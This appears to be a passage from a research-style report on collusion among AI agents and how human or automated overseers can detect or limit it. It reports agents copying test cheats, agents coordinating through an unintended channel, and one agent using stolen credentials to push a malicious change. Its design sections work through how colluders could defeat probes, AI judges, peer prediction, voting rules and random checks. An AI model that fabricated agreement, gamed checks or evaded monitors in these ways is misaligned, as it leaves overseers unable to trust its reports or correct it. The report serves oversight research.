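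The 68% is still high. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats, 59 went on to cheat, though some might have cheated anyway. The result suggests that catching a false report does not stop it from influencing other agents that can still read it.

Cheating also spread in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat. Three rounds after its first cheat, the share of other agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Exposure to cheating neighbours was not random after the first round, so this comparison is less reliable than those in which Vaid wrote the record.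 The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated.

An honest agent could slow the spread by warning the others. When the record carried no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. However, after an automatic check accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

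### How copying becomes a uniform false report

Suppose that five agents each work on a problem that no honest program can pass. If each works alone and cheats 7% of the time, all five will pass about once in 600,000 problems. If instead the first cheats 7% of the time, and each of the other four sees its accepted code and cheats 94% of the time, all five will pass about once in 18:

0.07 × 0.94^4 ≈ 5.5%

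This illustration is rough because it combines rates from different conditions and treats the four later decisions as independent. But it shows how a failure that is rare in one agent can become common for the whole team.

An overseer who sees only the test results will receive five passes and may take them for five separate successes. The agents' messages will not reveal a plan, because there was no plan. Their programs may not look alike either, since the agents that cheated in Vaid's first experiment each wrote their own code. The effect on the evidence is nearly the same as if the five agents were copies of one agent. This falls short of full collusion because the agents had not agreed on anything, but it differs from correlated error in the usual sense because they had read the rule they broke.

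Unlike a planned collusion, imitation needs no secret channel, only a view of other agents' work, which many teams provide on purpose. It is probably also more fragile than a plan, because imitators have not agreed on how to answer an overseer's questions. The habit of cheating also did not pass easily to new agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

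In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check acted as an overseer, and many agents gave it the same false sign of success. The agents did not hide what they had done from anyone who read the code, as the AI reviewer's rejections show, and they did not vouch for one another.

### The step that is still missing

Researchers have observed agents that found one another without permission, coordinated toward a goal their developers would have rejected, and built tools to falsify their records. They have also observed many agents giving an automated check the same misleading result. None of these cases involved agents colluding on a false verdict after an overseer had asked each of them for an independent one.

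That absence is only weak evidence that they would refuse. The tests scored each agent on its own work, so the agents had nothing to gain by vouching for one another. In a code review, agreeing on a false verdict could be the easiest way to succeed. The Hugging Face agents gave up their own chances to help the group and never reported it to a human, which suggests that some of them might have gone along with a false verdict. But they seldom thought about deceiving people, and they might have been more reluctant to lie to a human reviewer than to fool a scorer.

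METR's own investigation came close to showing how agreement among colluders can affect an overseer. One of the Hugging Face attackers had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. METR used an AI model to analyse the transcripts, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second copy of the model to review the analysis, the second copy replied that it might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board. METR saw no sign that either copy was misleading it on purpose. The attackers had not written their approvals for a reviewer to read, but the second copy still counted them in the attacker's favour.

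## Detecting collusion from outcomes and from model internals

An overseer can find collusion in agents' messages only if the agents discuss it where the overseer can see it, in words the overseer understands. The Hugging Face attackers talked through a channel that OpenAI had not meant them to have, and agents that copy an accepted cheat don't need to discuss it. Two research groups have therefore looked for other evidence. One compares agents' choices with the best choices they could have made for the team, and the other examines the numbers that models compute internally.

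### AI judges that read the conversation

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on blackjack games with four AI players. The judges read only the players' public chat. In half the games, one player tracked the cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet heavily. The pair invented a new code in private before each game, so their public chat looked much like everyone else's.

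| Judge and its instructions | Colluding games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, look for anything suspicious | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown collusion in committee votes | 11 | 0 |
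| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting and shown examples | 20 | 0 |

With general instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 caught every colluding game only because it flagged every game. Its perfect score in the last row shows that the chat contained usable evidence, but the judge needed to know the scheme in advance. When given examples of a different kind of collusion, it found only about half the cases. Messages can also sway the judges that read them, as the experiments on bandwagon bias showed.

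### Measuring what a coalition gains

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) examines agents' choices as well as their messages. Colosseum is a set of cooperative tasks in which agents divide up software jobs, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings. In the software task, each agent knows its own skills and free time, discusses plans with the others, and then claims one job or none. The team earns points for each job it covers, with more for urgent jobs, and loses points for effort and when two agents claim the same job. These rules give every combination of choices a score, so the researchers can work out the best joint result.

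The team's regret is the best possible total points minus the actual total. An individual agent's regret is how many more points it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

Suppose the best plan for four agents earns 40 points, but they earn 30, so the team's regret is 10. Two of the agents form a coalition, and each could have earned 1 more point. The other two wrongly believed that their best jobs were taken, and each could have earned 4 more. The coalition advantage is the difference, 4 − 1 = 3 points.

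The team's total can hide a coalition's gain. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that distributes supplies and were told to benefit themselves without lowering the overall result. Their teams' regret stayed about the same as an honest team's, yet the coalitions usually had a positive advantage.

Nakamura and colleagues combine coalition advantage with a score from an AI judge, GPT-5.4, which rates collusion in the agents' messages from 0 to 5. In direct collusion, both measures rise. In attempted collusion, which they call "collusion on paper", the agents discuss a plan but their choices don't benefit the coalition. In hidden collusion, the choices benefit the coalition but the judge gives the messages a low score.

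### A private channel between two agents

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents would collude unprompted by giving two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel and no hint about how to use it. They ran the test with 19 models and compared each team with the same team using only a public channel. In another version, they told the pair to maximise its own combined reward.

With that instruction, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 15. Without it, advantage rose in 11 models, but the judge's score rose by at least one point in only two. An honest pair would beat the comparison team about half the time by chance, so the rise in 11 models may not reflect hidden collusion. Averaged over the models, advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the private channel may have had no effect on choices.

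The judge's score did rise reliably, by 0.51 points on average. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the unprompted behaviour as mainly attempted collusion. Even that description may be too strong, because in one of their examples the pair used the channel only to avoid claiming the same job. The channel also gave the pair more chances to talk, so even a clear gain would not have shown that secrecy caused it.

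The best evidence of hidden collusion comes from GPT-4.1-Mini, which the researchers retested on 50 randomised versions of the task. The private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30), while the judge's score rose by only 0.13 points. The researchers call this result exploratory. They had picked the model because it showed a large gain in the first ten versions, and they appear to have counted those ten again.

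Nakamura and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for coalition advantage, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The difference between GPT-4.1-Mini's paired runs had a standard deviation of about 7.5. If the differences follow a bell curve, advantage would rise in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% if the channel had no effect. With equal numbers of honest and affected teams, flagging every rise would therefore produce almost as many false alarms as detections. The measure can reveal a tendency over many runs but is nearly useless for judging a single run.

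Three human annotators rated 36 conversations, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual annotator did. This shows that the judge rates messages roughly as a person would, but it doesn't show that either can detect a plan the agents don't mention in their messages.

### Repeated claims, networks and persuasion

Colosseum also tests fabricated agreement. In its meeting task, several colluding agents repeated the same false claim, such as that a particular colleague was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose with the number of colluders, roughly in proportion in most networks. In Asch's experiment, by contrast, adding opponents beyond three or four had little further effect. The false claim affected the team's score less than its beliefs, so an overseer watching only the score could have missed how far the claim had spread.

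When each colluder instead lied about a different colleague, the team's score fell further but fewer agents believed the lies. Belief in the lies often stayed low in networks where every agent was at most two steps from any other, because honest agents could easily compare what they had heard. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-Mini. Nakamura and colleagues report that verifying claims significantly reduced the spread of false ones.

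They also conclude that persuasion generally helps a coalition, but their detailed results are more mixed. They tried three tactics in the software task: presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming authority, and offering favours. Across 27 combinations of model, network and tactic, the coalition's average regret fell in 13 and rose in 14. Each average covers only five randomised versions of the task. Presenting poor choices as helpful and claiming authority each helped the coalition in five of nine combinations. The first never raised regret by more than about 40%, but claiming authority multiplied it by more than 2.6 in the worst case. The colluders sometimes all went for the same attractive job and lost points for the overlap.

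### Reading several models at once

Rose and colleagues look for collusion in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They use probes, which are simple classifiers that learn which patterns in these numbers go with colluding rather than acting honestly.

The researchers trained the probe on committee decisions, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Four agents discussed the options and voted. In the colluding version, two of them had secret instructions to push the worse option and talked privately beforehand. Of 50 such runs, the researchers kept the 36 in which both agents clearly colluded. The probe scores each agent higher the more its activations resemble a colluder's.

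Since an overseer doesn't know which agents are colluding, the next step is to combine the readings into one measure for the group. Rose and colleagues tried five ways:

- the highest score in the group
- the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest
- a classifier that uses that gap together with the average, range and variance of the scores
- a classifier that uses the agents' full activations, ordered from most to least suspicious
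- the average similarity between the agents' activations, without using the scores

Suppose four agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0. The highest score is 3.0, and the gap between the averages of the top and bottom pairs is 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.6. If a heated topic raised all four scores to 3.0, the highest score would still look suspicious, but the gap would be zero. The gap would also be zero if all four agents were colluding equally. Rose and colleagues tested only groups in which at most half the agents colluded, so their results don't show whether any of these measures would catch five agents that all collude.

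They argue that no single measure is likely to be best in every case, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows in their activations.

### Accuracy on familiar and new tasks

The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They tested the probe on the familiar task, committee votes, in subject areas it had not seen. They then applied it without retraining to blackjack and six other kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. The table gives the result for the best of the five measures.

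| Model | Committee votes | New kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 (three kinds only) | 0.99 |

These figures are higher than an overseer should expect, because the researchers could see which measure had worked best, while an overseer has to choose one beforehand. On blackjack with GPT-OSS, the five measures ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Similarity between activations did best there but worst on new kinds of work with Llama and Qwen.

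In the code review task, a programmer submitted code with a hidden security flaw, and one of three reviewers helped by commenting only on cosmetic details. The best measure reached at least 0.93 for three of the models and 0.80 for GPT-OSS, but each model had at most six colluding and six honest runs.

AUROC does not measure how many false alarms an overseer would face. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best measure for Llama caught only 38% of colluding groups in the new kinds of work, though one measure caught all of them in blackjack. The 1% is also uncertain, because there were only 36 honest runs of the new kinds of work. A single false alarm would have meant a rate of nearly 3%, and seeing none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

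Accuracy also fell in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best measure for Qwen was 0.64 on the new kinds of work, down from 0.88 with two among four. Telling agents that they were being evaluated had a smaller effect, lowering Qwen's best average over all the new tasks from 0.89 to 0.83. In later work cited by Rose and colleagues, Das and colleagues told colluding agents about the monitoring. The probes still ranked groups well, but they could miss many more colluders at a fixed threshold.

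Probing for collusion requires access to every agent's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and so does anyone who runs a model with openly available weights, according to *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, 2026). A company that rents a closed model over the internet would need the provider to run the probes.

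### Collusion without instructions

A probe may detect that an agent has been told to collude, rather than that it is colluding. When Rose and colleagues read the activations, the text the colluders' models were processing included their secret instructions. As a check, the researchers trained another probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it couldn't. But no agent in either half had secret instructions, so this check can't rule out that a probe detects only the instructions.

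A better test uses collusion that nobody asked for. Rose and colleagues used an existing experiment in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A fault in the set-up prevents the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but some accept the work anyway. An overseer who received those acceptances would see approvals of work that had not been properly checked.

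The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The best of the five measures reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than chance. An AI judge that read the agents' justifications and later reflections found open talk of collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded. Both methods may therefore have missed real collusion, or there may have been less of it than the researchers counted.

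### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of groups collude, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest groups. Out of 10,000 groups, it flags 90 of the 100 colluding groups and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged groups, about 15%, are colluding.

The alarm is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, but the starting odds were 99 to 1 against collusion. The same calculation applies to the measured detectors. A probe that flags 38% of colluding groups and 1% of the others has a ratio of 38. About 28% of the groups it flags would be colluding, but it would miss 62 of the 100 that collude. Claude Sonnet 5, when told about card counting, flagged 95% of colluding groups and 45% of the others. Its ratio is about 2, so only 2% of the groups it flagged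 would be colluding.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of collusion. The absence of an alarm can be more useful. With a 5% chance of collusion, five unanimous reports that a code change is safe had a likelihood ratio of about 7. If a detector that catches 90% of collusion and has a 5% false alarm rate raises no alarm, the chance of collusion drops to about 0.6% and the ratio rises to about 57. An alarm raises the chance of collusion to 49% and lowers the ratio to about 1.3. These figures assume that the detector works equally well whether the change is safe or unsafe.

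Repeated readings could make alarms more reliable. Two independent alarms from the same detector would raise the probability of collusion from 15% to 77% in the first example, but readings from the same agents may share errors and so not be independent. Rose and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the evidence from successive interactions and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. If, given the earlier readings, each factor averages at most 1 for honest groups, the chance of ever wrongly flagging such a group is at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts. They have not yet tested the method on agents.

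### Work with no known best result

In a real code review, nobody can calculate the best joint result or the points each agent gave up. Nakamura and colleagues allow the result of normal operation as the baseline instead. An overseer could have a team review the same changes with and without a suspected channel and compare the quality of the verdicts. This would require a reliable measure of quality, such as flaws found later, and many repetitions, because individual runs vary so much.

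The overseer would also need to know which agents to suspect. Colosseum assumes that the coalition's members are known. Without that knowledge, an overseer of six agents would have 15 possible pairs to check. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest team would have a 54% chance of triggering at least one. In longer projects, a choice may also affect the result only much later. Nakamura and colleagues suggest estimating how such work would have turned out if the coalition had acted differently, but they leave this to future research.

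Probes need examples of honest and colluding agents doing similar work, though they don't need a best result. Researchers use the honest examples to set the false alarm rate, and would need about 300 honest runs without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Examples of unprompted collusion are harder to get. When Rose and colleagues tried to recreate part of the Hugging Face incident with an open-weight model, only four agents in 1,152 runs shared a solution on the message board. Researchers can easily produce more examples by telling agents to collude, but a probe trained on those may not detect agents that collude without being told to.

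## Collecting reports so that fabricated agreement carries less weight

An overseer who can't reliably detect collusion can still collect reports in ways that make agreement harder to fabricate, or base the decision on something other than agreement. Every such design guards against some kinds of false agreement but not others.

### Separate answers

In the simplest design, each agent inspects the work alone and commits to a verdict before it sees anyone else's. This keeps agents from copying a cheat that was already accepted, as Vaid's agents did, or abandoning a correct answer because their peers gave a wrong one. The overseer also writes down a view before opening the reports, a step that sharply reduced errors in Deutsch and Gerard's experiments.

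Separating the agents does not help if they agreed on an answer beforehand, and they may not even need to have talked. Agents that run on the same model, and have the same reason to approve a bad change, can each guess what the others will do by asking what they would do themselves. They can also coordinate through the record of earlier rounds. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran an online game in which players could not talk but saw a summary of what the others had previously reported. In one version, every player in almost half the groups ended up giving the same report, regardless of what each had seen.

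Each review should therefore use a fresh copy of each agent, with no access to past verdicts. The agents also shouldn't share any service that one can write to and another can read. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found one another through such a service.

Isolated agents can't correct each other's mistakes. An overseer can restore some of that correction by letting them talk after each has committed to a verdict, and keeping the verdicts from both before and after the discussion. A changed verdict is useful if it comes with a new test result, but adds no evidence if the agent changed it only because it heard the others' verdicts.

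### Different model families

Using models from different developers makes it less likely that all five agents miss the same flaw, but it helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Matching wrong answers were more common between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

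Part of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as an error. But shared failures also appear in working software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which three AI-written versions of a program voted on each output, which cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

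*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, for recent models, the correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements treats n measurements with correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five copies of one model would be worth about 1.2 independent agents, and five different models about 1.9.

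Models from different families can still make the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from a different family than the judge did not reduce the errors the two shared. The errors of the judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. An overseer should therefore choose models whose errors overlapped little on past work, such as old code changes whose flaws are now known. In forecasting, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that the best combinations mixed accurate models that differed from one another. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its predictions were less correlated with those of the other leading models.

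An AI overseer can share the agents' errors too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Gradient Institute recommends mixing methods as well as models, for example by adding human review and rule-based checks.

Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy if some of them are weaker. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the vote also rejected correct answers that weren't guesses.

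### Can diversity prevent collusion?

These figures describe honest models. It is a further question whether different models would also refuse to collude. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that an overseer can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay adapted from that report, he lists the conditions that matter:

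| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | few need to take part | many need to take part |
| One agent refuses | the others can still succeed | the scheme fails |
| Histories and aims | they are similar | they differ or conflict |
| Communication | any two agents can talk | information flows through a few channels |
| Decisions | they repeat and others can see them | each happens once, with little to see |
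| Knowledge of the situation | all the agents share it | they do not share it |

Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions in the last column. Competing proposals improve answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Any one of those critics could also expose a scheme.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of plan in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that AIs smart enough to matter will collude. They compare the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by keeping its factions at odds and paying informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves. Monitors are a further problem because they must be clever enough to understand the other AIs' tricks but not so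 clever that they might betray their owners too. They also point out that models trained separately can already send each other hidden messages.

Such AIs might collude even if their aims conflict. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several AIs could build a single successor to represent their combined goals. Each AI would then gain something it might lose by siding with humans.

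The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different systems. Drexler imagines systems that answer one question at a time with no memory of the last, while Yudkowsky and Soares imagine agents that have lasting goals and can reason about one another's plans. Drexler's argument therefore depends on whether an overseer can keep the agents within his conditions, while Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on whether collusion would serve the agents' goals.

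The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. Almost all the agents ran on the same model, shared an open channel and interacted for days, all conditions that Drexler associates with collusion. But OpenAI had not intended them to have the channel, so avoiding those conditions was harder than "readily" implies. METR also found no agent that tried to alert a human, and some agents thought they had no way to. A design that relies on one agent reporting the others has to give every agent a way to do so.

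With only five reviewers, an overseer has more to gain from making collusion fail if even one agent refuses. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of being willing to collude. If their choices are independent, all five will be willing about 3% of the time. If they run on one model and always choose alike, all five will be willing 50% of the time. An overseer cannot tell which case is closer to the truth by measuring correlated errors, because models that make different mistakes might still respond alike to a chance to collude.

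### The surprisingly popular answer

An overseer that knows how accurate each agent is can give more weight to the votes of the more accurate ones. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if agents err independently, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability x on a yes-or-no question is ln(x / (1 − x)). An agent that is right 90% of the time then has a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote five agents that are right 60% of the time, whose weights add up to 2.03. But an agent that behaves well until its weight is high can do more damage when it starts to collude.

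*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that needs no record of people's past accuracy. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the true answer is no, and 90% would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. Everyone knows these two percentages and initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Each person also has a private hunch, which decides their vote and shifts their beliefs:

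| Vote | Share of people | Probability they give to Philadelphia | Share of yes votes they predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% |
| No | 40% | 20% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% |

The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73% yes votes. Only 60% of people vote yes, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no", the correct answer, wins. Both groups expect a yes majority because people who know about Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, and people who don't know about it expect most others to agree with them.

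Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split nearly evenly.

The rule may help less with AI agents. Ai and colleagues analysed a version that estimates the predictions from how the agents' past answers are related. In their model, this version favoured the correct answer no more, on average, than a majority vote did. They argue that capable AI models have less of the shared bias that the rule corrects. The Colombian law test gives some reason to doubt this, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The rule could still be useful where shared misconceptions are common and some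 agents know about them.

Colluding agents can defeat the rule easily. If all five agents vote "safe", the actual share is 100%, and no prediction can exceed that, so the rule can never overturn a unanimous panel. It can also give a minority more power than a simple vote would. Suppose three honest agents vote "unsafe" and each predicts that 30% of the votes will be "safe", while two colluders vote "safe" and predict 0%. The actual share of "safe" votes is 40%, which is higher than the average prediction of 18%, so the rule picks "safe" even though most of the agents voted "unsafe".

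Prelec and colleagues warn about dishonest predictions and suggest scoring people on how accurate their predictions are. That would penalise the two colluders for predicting 0%, but not a group that controls all five votes, because it can predict its own votes perfectly.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a report for what it reveals about other reports. It assumes that someone who has really examined the work can help predict what other honest examiners will find. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. A separate model estimates the probability of one agent's answer, first without seeing a second agent's answer and then after seeing it. The second agent's reward is the logarithm of the later estimate minus the logarithm of the earlier one, so no one needs to know the correct answer to calculate it.

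The method can work with a very weak predictor. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it with rewards from a predictor about a sixtieth of its size. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. By contrast, ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by lying if the rest are honest, and that no other equilibrium gives agents a higher reward. But they say their proofs do not cover collusion. Suppose, for example, that honest agents are right 80% of the time, so two of them agree 68% of the time, and the predictor's estimates reflect this. Before it sees any answers, the predictor gives "safe" a probability of 50%. An honest agent receives a reward of ln(0.68 / 0.5)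 = 0.31 when the other agent agrees and ln(0.32 / 0.5) = −0.45 when it does not, or 0.07 on average. Colluders who always say "safe" receive 0.31 every time. The predictor could stop rewarding them once it learned that their agreement was certain, but until then fabricated agreement earns more than four times the average reward for honesty.

In experiments with four participants, Qiu and colleagues told one, two or three of them to deceive. One predictor penalised a single deceiver but rewarded deception when there were two or three deceivers. A much smaller predictor still favoured honesty with two deceivers, but gave mixed results with three. Deceivers who had also agreed on a story would presumably be harder to catch.

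Gao and colleagues used a game to test an older form of peer prediction on people. Each player privately received one of two kinds of candy, reported which it was, and earned money that depended on another player's report. Players earned $1.50 each a round if everyone always reported M&M's, but an average of $0.91 if everyone reported honestly. Over 20 rounds, the share of three-player groups in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. About 5% of groups ended up reporting honestly.

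Gao and colleagues then changed the payments so that four matching reports earned $0.15 each, while honesty earned an average of $0.50. Fewer than 2% of groups settled on M&M's, but none became honest. Penalising unanimity stopped one false pattern but didn't give players enough reason to tell the truth. When players received a flat $0.90, two thirds were honest throughout, but they also played alone and could not see anyone else's reports, so the payment may not be the only cause. The result still suggests that rewarding agents for matching one another could encourage the fabricated agreement an overseer wants to prevent.

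### Voting with faulty members

Computer scientists have studied how a group can reach a decision when some members may fail in any way, including by telling different members different things. They call such failures Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. If members can't sign their messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are faulty.

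When messages are unsigned, loyal generals can be sure of reaching agreement only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. Suppose there are three generals, including the commander. One hears "attack" from the commander, while the other claims that the commander said "retreat". The first can't tell whether the commander gave two different orders or the other general is lying, because the messages are the same in both cases. A fourth general can break the tie. By this bound, five agents can withstand one traitor, and withstanding two requires seven. Signatures remove the bound because they prevent anyone from misquoting the commander.

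The guarantee ensures that the loyal members reach the same decision, and that they follow the commander's order if the commander is loyal. An overseer also needs the decision to be right, which the guarantee does not ensure. If the five agents report directly to the overseer, nobody has to relay messages, and three honest agents can outvote two colluders, but only if all three are right. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of five honest, independent agents wrongly approves an unsafe change about 6% of the time. With two colluders who always say "safe", one mistake among the other three is enough to approve the change, and the rate rises to 49%.

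Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured how much deceptive agents harm a mixture of agents, a system that passes answers through layers of models. Three models wrote advice, three more wrote new advice after reading it, and a final model chose an answer. The questions were about long passages that the final model could not see. The final model alone was right 37.9% of the time. With honest advisers who each had only part of the passage, accuracy rose to 92.8%, but one deceptive adviser in the second layer cut it to 44.3%.

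This was the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found. When every adviser had the whole passage, a single deceptive agent reduced one system's accuracy from 97% to 88%. Three reduced it to between 23% and 64%, depending on their positions in the system. The honest advisers also knew the correct answers, unlike real reviewers.

The defences are inspired by how Venice elected its ruler, the doge, alternating lotteries with secret votes so that no family could control the result. In one defence, the final model answers several times, each time with a different subset of the advice, and the most common answer wins. Other defences sort texts into two groups by similarity, then either tell the final model which group each text is in or discard the smaller group.

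| Defence against one deceptive agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Label the groups of similar advice | 55% |
| Answer from different subsets, then vote | 61% |
| Answer from different subsets, then discard the smaller group of answers | 80% |
| Discard the smaller group of advice | 82% |

Three advisers form seven possible subsets, and a single deceiver belongs to four of them, which may explain why voting recovered so little. With two deceivers, only one subset would be free of them. Discarding the smaller group would do even worse, because if two advisers told the same false story, the defence would probably remove the honest one. Wolf and colleagues tested their defences only against a single deceiver, so the results give no evidence that these defences protect against collusion.

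### Random checks

An overseer can also check some of the agents' claims directly. If 10% of a large number of claims are false, 20 random checks will find at least one false claim with a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Unlike the voting rules, this calculation does not depend on how many agents collude. It does depend on several other assumptions:

| Situation | Chance that 20 checks find a false claim |
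|---|---|
| 10% of claims are false and every check is reliable | 88% |
| 10% are false, but a check misses half of the false claims it examines | 64% |
| 1% are false and every check is reliable | 18% |
| One claim in 200 is false and every check is reliable | 10% |

Colluders decide how many false claims to make, and one may be enough to mislead an overseer. If the overseer checks twenty claims and finds none false, it can be 95% confident only that no more than about 14% of all the claims are false, so it could still have missed one.

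The overseer should wait until the agents have committed to their claims and then pick at random which ones to check. Agents that can predict which claims will be checked will keep those claims true. The checks also have to use evidence that the agents can't alter, which rules out a guideline collection that they can edit.

Colluders can avoid false claims by reporting only favourable facts, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so an overseer should draw the sample from a list of everything the change affects, not from what the agents chose to mention.

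### Rewarded and assigned dissent

An overseer can reward agents for finding flaws or assign one of them to argue against approval. Studies of human groups give some support for assigning a critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than expert advice alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that people who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than people assigned to disagree, perhaps because listeners discount objections from someone whose job is to object.

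An AI critic's objection deserves a similar discount. If the critic objects to every change, its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the flaw it points to can count as evidence. A critic's failure to find a flaw can be more informative. Suppose a critic finds a real flaw in 60% of unsafe changes and never in safe ones. Finding nothing is then 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as likely for a safe change as for an unsafe one. In *Refute-or-Promote*, an agent with a different assignment overturned a unanimous dismissal of a real flaw, so assigned roles can help AI teams too, although one case is little evidence of how often they do.

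Rewards can set how sure an agent should be before it objects. Suppose it earns four points for a flaw that the overseer confirms and loses one point for a false alarm. If its probability of being right is p, objecting gains points on average when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 20%. A larger penalty would produce fewer false alarms but also fewer early warnings.

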